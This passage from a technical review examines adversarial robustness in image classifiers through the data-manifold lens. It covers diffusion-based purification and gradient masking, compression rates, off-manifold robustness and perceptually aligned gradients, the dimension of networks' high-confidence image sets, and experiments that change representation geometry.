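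This matters for attacks, because a perturbation that works for one set of draws may fail for the next. Perturbations computed for two different sets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. Averaging gradients over many draws raised the similarity with the best attack on a given set only to 0.17. Liu and Wei therefore also let the attack use the same draws as the purifier:

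| Attack on diffusion purification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draws | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradients averaged over draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same draws for attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

They attribute most of the apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by randomness. Another group fixed the randomness and measured an even lower figure for CIFAR-10, 16.8%.

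However, fixing the draws changes the threat model. An attacker who cannot predict them has to find one perturbation that works for most draws, and may not be able to reach 23.7%. That figure measures how often an error exists for a particular set of draws. It is the better measure of whether the denoiser itself removes perturbations, but it may be too pessimistic about a purifier whose randomness stays secret. For that case, the figures from averaged gradients are upper estimates, which a better search could lower.

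### Compression toward the manifold

With the randomness fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function $f$, and one can measure how much it shrinks a small perturbation $\eta$. Liu and Wei call this the compression rate:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

A rate of 0.25 means that two inputs a distance of 1 apart come out 0.25 apart. Both outputs may be far from the clean image, but they are close to each other. A purifier can therefore protect a classifier without recovering the clean image, as long as the classifier correctly labels the purified version of that image.

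More noise gave stronger compression and more robustness. At 10 diffusion steps, the rate was 0.552 and robust accuracy with fixed randomness was 0.1%. At 50 steps they were 0.299 and 8.6%, and at 150 steps they were 0.201 and 35.3%.

The relationship arises because the purifier shrinks the attack budget. A rate of 0.231, for example, reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 1.8/255. Robust accuracy should then equal the share of purified images that the classifier alone still labels correctly at the smaller budget. For three types of diffusion sampling at 100 steps, the predicted robust accuracies were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The first two predictions may be too high because the rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less.

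The density gradient determines which directions shrink. For Gaussian data, a step of size $h$ along it multiplies a perturbation in a direction of variance $\sigma_i^2$ by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the variance is 1 along the line and 0.01 across it, a step of 0.005 multiplies the part of a perturbation along the line by 0.995 and the part across it by 0.5. After ten steps, 95% of the part along the line remains, but only 0.1% of the part across it. Liu and Wei derive a similar result for real diffusion models, assuming that the data have a few directions of high variance and many of low variance. They also tracked random perturbations during denoising and found that they were compressed strongly at first and then less, as expected if the off-manifold part disappears first.

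This is some of the clearest evidence that a model of the data can remove off-manifold sensitivity. It also explains a limitation, because changes along the manifold pass through almost intact. Dai and colleagues report that existing purifiers do poorly against unrestricted adversarial examples, which an attacker creates with a generative model instead of by adding a small perturbation to a photograph. If such an image already resembles the data, it contains no off-manifold change for a purifier to remove.

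Dai and colleagues also give a reason to distrust tests in which the attack does not account for the purifier. Rounding attacked ImageNet images to whole pixel values made about 38% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples fail, and a smoothing filter raised robust accuracy to 55.85%. Neither step uses knowledge of the manifold. Adversarial examples often lie just across the decision boundary, so almost any change that the attack was not designed for can make some of them fail.

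### More noise, closer to the input

Nguyen and colleagues add much more noise than DiffPure does, and compensate by pulling the image back toward the input during denoising. Pulling it all the way back would also restore the perturbation, so they pull it toward a random point in a ring around the input and stop pulling before the last denoising steps. Without that early stop, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

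On CIFAR-10, they report 59.52% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients, compared with 55.82% for the best earlier purifier and 46.84% for DiffPure. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they report 44.23% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.15% for the earlier purifier. Their method takes about one second per ImageNet image instead of 47.

The ImageNet lead is small for a test on 512 images, where sampling error is about two percentage points. AutoAttack is also a weak test of this defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence had 71.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly twelve points more than under PGD with averaged gradients, so the ImageNet figure may be too high by a similar margin.

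Nguyen and colleagues say that the method does not rely on masked gradients, but also conjecture that its extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates. A test with fixed randomness, like Liu and Wei's, would separate this effect from true compression. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD, without needing a diffusion model at test time.

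## What robust networks have in common geometrically

If the manifold argument is right, a robust network's outputs should change mainly along the data manifold and much less in directions that leave it. This should hold even for networks made robust by adversarial training, which does not use the shape of the data. Experiments partly confirm this near real images. Researchers have also compared networks on inputs far from any real image, but those results are harder to interpret.

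### Off-manifold robustness and the input gradient

Changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for a class usually produces a grainy-looking version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the result often resembles the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same with randomised smoothing, another defence, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input. They suggested that all robust classifiers might have such perceptually aligned gradients.

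Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with the data manifold. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if noise in the normal directions changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. For small Gaussian noise $u$ with normal part $u_N$, the measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_N)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_N f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

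The limit follows because a small step $u$ changes $f$ by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the mean square of this change is the squared gradient norm times the noise variance. A low $\rho$ therefore means the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. For the classifier $t+cs$ on the horizontal axis, $\rho = c^2/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.99 for $c=10$ and 0.01 for $c=0.1$. A low $\rho$ does not guarantee robustness. It is a ratio, so the decision boundary may still cross the manifold close to an image.

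Penalties that treat all directions alike can still lower $\rho$, because only their tangent part conflicts with fitting the labels. In the earlier example of training on noise, the score $at+bs$ lost its vertical weight $b$ while $a$ stayed at 0.99. A penalty a thousand times stronger would also cut $a$ to 0.09, and the classifier would hardly respond to the data. Srinivas and colleagues have a proof only for linear models and acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks.

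### What an optimal classifier would do

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier is off-manifold robust. A Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the image. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, this probability is undefined everywhere else, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that such a classifier can still have adversarial examples there. Srinivas and colleagues therefore assume a slightly noisy data distribution, which gives every image some probability. Bayes' rule then gives

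$$\nabla \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x\mid j).$$

Their proof assumes that every density gradient on the right is tangent to the manifold. Near a thin manifold, however, density gradients are mostly normal to it, a property TASER relies on. The conclusion can still hold, because the normal components cancel if they are the same for every class.

Suppose the blue class is centred on $(1,0)$ and the red class on $(-1,0)$, each with a standard deviation of 1 along the axis and 0.01 across it. The optimal score for blue against red is $2t$, which ignores the vertical direction. Now move the red class up by 0.02. The optimal score becomes

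$$2t - 200s + 2,$$

and $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9999. An optimal classifier is off-manifold robust in this sense only if the classes do not differ in directions of low variance. Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features are differences of that kind.

Srinivas and colleagues narrow the claim further, from the data manifold to a "signal manifold". If the background of a photograph is unrelated to the class, an optimal classifier ignores it, so the classifier's gradient should be zero there. They tested this by placing a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. Robust training therefore helps a network ignore an irrelevant region, which is not quite the same as ignoring directions in which the data never vary.

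### Three regimes of robustness

In their main test, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an input-gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They took the tangent directions from an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions. They moved images a fixed distance in random tangent or normal directions and measured how much each network's output changed.

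With little or no regularisation, steps off the manifold changed the output more than steps along it. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness, and it agrees with the slight tilt toward normal directions that Shamir and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Stronger regularisation reduced off-manifold sensitivity while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, which Srinivas and colleagues call Bayes-aligned robustness. Beyond some point, which they call excessive robustness, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

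By a standard measure of visual similarity, the networks' input gradients were also most like the density gradient from a diffusion model in the middle regime, for all three training methods. On small ImageNet images, the similarity again rose and then fell as adversarial training got stronger.

Three different methods agree, and none of them uses the manifold, which is good evidence that the pattern is general. But the pattern is weaker than one would expect from the definition of $\rho$. With 128 tangent directions and 2,944 normal ones, a network that is equally sensitive in all of them still has 96% of its squared gradient in the normal part. $\rho$ would fall to one half only if a tangent step changed the output 4.8 times as much as a normal step of the same size. So a network in this experiment can be more robust off the manifold than on it while most of its gradient still points off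 the manifold.

Perceptually aligned gradients may help cause robustness as well as result from robust training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have such gradients. These networks became significantly more robust to attacks, and better alignment gave more robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies the same idea to explaining classifiers. It measures distances between images with the features of robust networks, so that a path from one class to another passes through plausible images.

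### The set of images a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues ask about the whole input space. For each class $c$, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

The set for each class need not be a manifold in the usual sense. The hypothesis is that in ordinary networks this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, so every image is close to the set of every class. More robust networks should then have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from a typical point.

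Nobody can list such a set, so they sample it:

1. Draw an image of pure noise, with each value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Change it repeatedly in the direction that most increases $\log p(c\mid x)$, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
3. Stop when the network's confidence in the class reaches the threshold.

They measure the spread of up to a million such samples with the participation ratio,

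$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. Two directions with variances 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2. Variances of 1 and 0.25 give 1.47, and variances of 1 and 0.0001 give 1.0002. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is distributed over flat directions. For the 32 images with one moving white dot, it is therefore 31, not 1.

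The networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The participation ratios included the following:

| Images | Participation ratio | Values per image |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | 3,072 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
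| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Samples from an ordinary ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. The squared distance from the starting noise to the final sample rose as the ratio fell, from almost zero to about 600. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues compared only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy and lowered the confidence threshold to 80%.

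For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio was about 135,000. The samples looked like noise whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Samples from robust CIFAR-10 networks mostly looked like noise too, but a few classes with low ratios gave recognisable pictures. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these were deer, dogs and horses, with ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

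A simple model explains why dimension and distance might be related. If the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions, the average squared distance from a noise image to it is at least $(D-d)/6$. This bound is 2 for $d=3{,}060$ and 470 for $d=250$. But the model cannot give more than $D/6 = 512$, so the measured value of 600 suggests that the sampling procedure does not find the nearest point.

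### How much depends on the starting noise

Strictly speaking, all of these sets have the full 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 90% at one image, it is also above 90% throughout a small ball around that image. The participation ratio describes only the samples, which depend on where the sampling starts.

For ordinary networks, the starting noise can account for the whole result. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because random error makes the measured variances slightly unequal. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's ratio was about 3,060. At the image size CLIP uses, a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 131,000, which is also close to the reported value.

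An informal re-run on the blog mindthemanifold started from uniform colours instead of noise and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a TwoNN estimate of about 13. Uniform colours vary along three dimensions (red, green and blue), so these samples seem to have kept the spread of their starting points too.

This objection doesn't affect the distance result. An ordinary network will classify almost any noise image as a truck after a tiny change, which is a striking failure however one measures dimension. But the two predictions are not independent tests. If samples barely move from the noise, their ratio has to be high. Moving far allows a lower ratio but doesn't guarantee it, since shifting every image by the same amount in the same direction would leave the spread unchanged.

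A low ratio can also mislead. Making each image in a set of pure noise randomly brighter or darker, with a standard deviation of 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers the ratio from 3,072 to about 250, ignoring values pushed outside the scale. Yet the images still vary as much as before in every other direction. Salvatore and colleagues have evidence against such a simple explanation for robust networks. In these networks, the variances were spread over a much wider range of sizes, and the TwoNN estimate also fell, to about 150 for the most robust. That estimate is only a lower bound because it kept rising with more samples, but the order of the networks stayed the same.

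Confidence is another possible confounder. As with boundary thickness, multiplying all of a network's scores by ten brings the points where it is 90% confident closer to the decision boundary without moving the boundary. Robust networks tend to be less confident. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues report typical confidences of 60% to 70% on correctly classified images, below their 80% threshold. The set they sample may therefore exclude most real photographs of the class. Some of the extra distance may also reflect low confidence rather than a more distant boundary.

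An attacker also does not need to reach 90% confidence. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24. A perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7, yet perturbations that small change about a fifth of the labels that Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network gets right on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from photographs closely track those from noise and are only slightly shorter, which answers the worry that noise images are unrepresentative, but not the one about confidence.

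### What samples can say about the whole set

The search method also determines which kind of sample one finds. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) represents an image as a sum of layers at resolutions from a single pixel to full size, and adjusts all of them at once to match a text according to CLIP. With small random shifts and added noise during the search, this produced natural-looking pictures, while adjusting the pixels directly produced images that look like noise. The images that CLIP matches to a text therefore include both kinds.

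The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People still recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs and, strictly speaking, also has full dimension. When mindthemanifold added noise that left the object recognisable, both dimension estimates for the human set rose to about 250, the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks. The blog also argues that dimension is a poor guide to volume, because a set of thin tubes could pass close to every image and still fill almost none of the space. Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people do, but they did not measure volume.

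*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method for estimating a dimension that is meaningful for sets of this kind. The method takes random flat slices of image space through a training image of another class and searches each slice for an image that the network assigns to the target class. Two flat spaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, so if slices of dimension $d^*$ are just large enough to reach 50% confidence, the set has an effective dimension of about $D-d^*$. For curved sets, this number also depends on how wide the set looks from the starting image, and therefore on how far away it is.

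On CIFAR-10, the dimension was above 3,000 for every class in a well-trained network. Fort and colleagues found that higher dimension went with better accuracy and more robustness, the opposite of the 2026 result. They measured robustness to random noise and natural corruptions, not to attacks, so both results can be true. Wider networks and more training data also raised the dimension, while combining several networks lowered it and still improved accuracy, so low dimension is not a general mark of a good classifier.

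### Correlation and intervention

The 18 networks differ in much more than the dimension of these sets. Stronger adversarial training, larger networks and more training images could each raise robust accuracy and also change the samples. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would take too much computation. They note that none of the networks was trained to have a low dimension, and that the correlation also holds on ImageNet among networks of broadly similar clean accuracy.

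One of their own results counts against a simple causal explanation. The network with 43% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as for pure noise. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while compressing some of its sets only a little, even if the highest robust accuracies go with much more compression.

The manifold argument also implies that, as networks become more robust, the principal directions of their samples should move closer to those of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found that this alignment increased only slightly, to just above the level expected from random directions. Srinivas and colleagues' results are more favourable, but they concern the immediate surroundings of real images. Robust training may align a network's behaviour with the data there and leave it largely arbitrary farther away, where an attacker limited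 to small perturbations cannot reach.

Measurements inside a network can seem to conflict with its robust accuracy. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares 45 small MNIST networks trained on three single-step attacks with three ordinary ones. It measures how far an attack moves each image's representation in the last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between images. The shifts were largest in the networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on.

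This reversal seems to come from unequal attacks. The attack in question scales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full budget, and it cost an ordinary network 5.5 points of accuracy where FGSM cost 23.2. When Ismalej and colleagues used FGSM on all networks at the largest budget, both measures gave the same order:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Relative shift |
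|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| On the weaker attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

To find out whether geometry causes robustness, one has to change the geometry and then attack the network. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, a study first released in 2025, did this for hidden representations. They train a fully connected network one layer at a time and freeze each layer before starting the next. The loss for a layer is

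$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| + \beta\, L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $d_F$ and $d_B$ measure the squared distances between representations of different classes and of the same class. The second term is the cross-entropy of a temporary classifier with fixed random weights. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, so the method asks for modest separation and does not collapse each class to a point.

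On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks were about as accurate as ones trained in the usual way, and they lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise. The deeper layers were the most robust. Ren and colleagues also measured how evenly the variance of the hidden representations was spread, using the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. This entropy fell from layer to layer, so the representations became effectively lower-dimensional. The weakest directions held less of the variance than they did under ordinary training.

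This is closer to a causal test than a comparison of existing networks, but the intervention changed the whole training procedure along with the geometry. Like manifold mixup, it acted on the representations of real images, which does not necessarily constrain the representations of slightly perturbed ones. FGSM is a weak test for such networks, especially since their units use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and can make gradients vanish. Testing with PGD and a gradient-free attack would show whether the robustness is real.
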